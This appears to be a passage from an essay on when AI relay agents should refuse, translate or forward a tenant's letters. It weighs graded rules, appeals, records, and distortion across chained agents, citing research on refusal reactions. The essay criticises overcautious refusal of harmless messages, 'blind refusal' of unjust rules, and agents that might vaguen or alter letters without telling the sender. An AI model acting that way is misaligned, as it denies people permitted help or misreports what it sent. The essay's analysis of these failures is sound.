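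An agent still shouldn't send a clear threat. The 0.9% in the table is an average over everything the filter flags, including many borderline messages. Suppose that half of the 100 harmful messages name a person, an injury and a deadline, and that one in 100,000 of the harmless messages does the same, perhaps as a joke or a line from a play. Then 50 real threats and about 10 harmless messages have those features, so a message with all three is a real threat about 83% of the time. The tenant's letter has all three, and nothing in it suggests a joke. The agent should judge her letter by its words and context rather than by the filter's average record.

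### The five messages again

| The tenant's message | Carry everything lawful | Full content policy | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The angry complaint | Send | Depends on what the policy says about insults | Send, after one question at most |
| The complaint with a slur, for translation | Translate and send | Refuse, if the policy bans slurs | Translate in full and hand back, or send if she has no practical way to do it |
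| The accusation of theft | Send, unless the agent knows it is false | Refuse, if the policy bars unverified accusations | Send after one question, or refuse if the agent knows it is false |
| The threat | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, and say so |
| The complaint to 500 strangers | Send, where the law allows unsolicited mail | Refuse, if the policy bans spam | Refuse the mass mailing, and say so |

The rules mostly agree on the angry complaint, but under a full content policy the answer depends on the provider. One as wary of controversy as Verizon was in 2007 might refuse to send the complaint. Under the graded rule it would have no reason to refuse, because the tenant wrote every word, only one man will read it, and it will at most annoy him.

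The slur is the hardest case to decide. A court interpreter or relay operator would have to repeat it, which favours sending. But the agent has to supply the Portuguese slur itself, and the word could hurt the landlord more than "greedy liar" would. Handing back the full translation preserves the tenant's meaning but protects the landlord very little. Its main value is that the tenant has to decide again, on her own, whether to send the message. A provider that preferred to ask her once and then send would depart only slightly from the graded rule, but leaving out the slur without telling her would break it.

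The rules give different answers about the accusation because the agent doesn't know whether it is true. A ban on unverified accusations would stop honest victims of theft along with liars. Under the graded rule, the agent tells the tenant that her landlord could sue if the claim is false, and asks whether she still wants to send it. The question gives an honest but angry person a chance to check her facts. If the agent has already read that she found the money behind the sofa, the accusation is clearly false and the agent should refuse to send it.

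This answer assumes the provider has something like a telegraph company's protection from libel claims. Without that protection, a cautious provider may hand the accusation back instead, and the tenant could reasonably accept this if she can send it herself.

Under all three rules, even the most permissive, the agent should refuse the threat, because a threat of violence is not a lawful message. If she had asked for a translation, handing it back to her would be wrong, since the agent would have put the threat into words the landlord understands. The agent can offer to write a firm demand for repairs instead.

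A filter that checks one letter at a time would pass all 500 letters to strangers, because each is the same lawful complaint. The graded rule counts the recipients. It would let the agent send the complaint to the landlord, and to 500 neighbours who had signed up for news about him.

### Model judgement and account controls

It makes sense for the model to handle clear threats and for the account system to handle mass mailings, since the account system can count the letters a user sends without reading them.

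The account system should start with the mildest step that works and suspend an account only for repeated or serious abuse, because a mistaken suspension stops all of the tenant's letters.

The agent also needs a way to handle other people's rules. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. If the landlord has announced that tenants may not contact the housing authority, an agent with this habit might refuse to send a complaint there. Under the graded rule, the agent would disregard his announcement, because breaking it harms nobody.

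### Notice and appeal

People take some refusals better than others, but the kind they like best would be a bad one for a relay. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people rate responses to requests with harmless or harmful motives. People preferred full compliance whatever the motive. The best-received alternative was a deliberately vague answer that looked cooperative and never mentioned a refusal. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

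A vague answer to a question may do little harm, but an agent that made a tenant's letter vaguer before sending it to her landlord would let her think he had received what she wrote. A provider that trained its agent to maximise users' satisfaction could teach it to alter their messages without telling them.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Their 599 participants each saw 18 exchanges in which an AI system answered correctly, answered wrongly or, for most groups, sometimes declined to answer. People were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A short explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. The AI refused because information was missing or conflicting, so people might react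 differently to an objection to their own words. Still, the result suggests that better explanations can't make up for a filter that refuses too often.

The agent should tell the tenant that it has not sent the letter, which passage caused the problem, and what she can do next, soon enough for her to act before Friday. Earlier research summarised in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that people consider a brief denial more frustrating and less useful than a response that informs or redirects them.

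She also needs someone who can reverse a mistake, as callers do when a telephone company wrongly blocks them. Whether a provider can afford this depends on how many mistakes it makes, and one that can't afford to review its refusals is probably refusing too much. If every refused sender in the example appealed and each review took five minutes, the filter with the 1% error rate would create about 841 hours of work per million messages, and the filter with the 0.1% rate about 91.

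Appeals can reduce the tenant's privacy, because a stranger may have to read the letter. The provider should therefore let the tenant choose between an appeal to a person and a second automatic check, and should not send every flagged letter to a reviewer by default.

### Records and privacy

Without a record, neither the tenant nor the provider can prove whether her agent changed a letter. But thieves, lawyers and governments would want to get hold of a full archive of everyone's letters. Relay law favours privacy by forbidding operators to keep a record of a conversation after the call.

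AI agents can do better than either extreme. The tenant could keep the complete record, with her original, the version sent, the time and any question the agent asked. For a forwarded letter, the provider could keep only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. Anyone with both letters could then check that they match, though someone could still guess a very short message by trying likely wordings. This doesn't work for a translation, which is supposed to differ from the original, so in that case the tenant needs both texts.

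OpenAI already wants its models to document their actions and explain how to reverse them. It also wants a structured record of what the user has authorised, including the permitted tools and a time limit. That record could easily include "send as written". A provider should also publish how often its agents refuse, by language and reason, which would expose a biased filter without revealing anyone's letters.

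### What recipients can do

Much of the case for filtering the tenant's messages is about protecting her landlord, but he can do some of that himself. He could tell his own agent to hide insults, summarise angry letters or block a stranger. He would then know that he was reading an edited version, and he could open the original. The tenant's agent could send exactly what she wrote without forcing him to read every word.

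The recipient's agent should not hide everything unpleasant. A threat to break his legs is the part of a letter he most needs to see, and a deadline for repairs may have legal consequences. He should also be able to tell easily that an agent translated or composed the letter.

### Several agents in a row

The tenant's letter may pass through her own agent, a translation agent, an email agent and the landlord's assistant. If each applies its own filter, more harmless messages get stopped. Suppose five agents each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another. A harmless message then has about a 95.1% chance (0.99^5) of getting through all five. Out of a million messages, the chain stops about 49,000 harmless ones, while a single filter would stop 9,999. The four extra filters can catch at most five more harmful messages, because the first missed only five.

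If all the agents used the same model, their mistakes would overlap and the total would be lower, but the extra filters would also catch less. Either way, the sender's side should filter a message once, at the start, when the tenant can answer questions. Later agents should pass the letter on unless they have new information, such as a notice that someone has hijacked her account. OpenAI requires sub-agents to work within the limits the user agreed with the first agent and to obey later orders to stop. That rule would suit a chain well if it also covered her instruction not to change the wording. But an agent from another company may not accept the first company's check. If it refuses the letter, the agents have to pass the refusal back to the tenant, or she will think her landlord is ignoring her.

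Agents in a chain can also gradually distort a message without refusing to relay it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had small models translate texts back and forth up to 100 times. In one extreme case, a news story originally reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load had destroyed a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it reported that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock, and that there had been an explosion. Translating through French caused much less distortion than Thai, and stricter instructions helped.

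Stronger models lose far fewer facts when they relay text. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed work instructions containing 12 facts through six agents in a row, in several formats. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every format, while a very small model kept between 61% and 82%. A single instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exact was enough for the strong model to keep them all. Ghafouri and Ferrara told their agents to share only "the important parts", and those agents lost most of a news article. The two experiments used different models and texts, but the contrast suggests that agents' instructions matter a great deal.

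Facts are also easier to preserve than anger. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, emotional language faded, especially morally charged negative emotion, which makes up most of the tenant's complaint. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a system that interviewed a sender and then answered the recipient's questions for them. The system lost or distorted information at each handover between agents and drifted towards formal, abstract language. The tenant's letter could therefore state the leak, the date and the deadline correctly but make her sound only mildly disappointed.

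Later agents can't reliably repair an early change. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along chains of the small model, and the wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. No later agent could have recovered the right name, because the message no longer contained it. The same would happen if the tenant's first agent turned "I will stop paying rent" into "I may need to consider my options". Later agents could relay that version faithfully and still deliver the wrong message. The simplest protection is to send the tenant's original message along the whole chain and have any agent that translates or summarises work from it, not from the previous agent's version.
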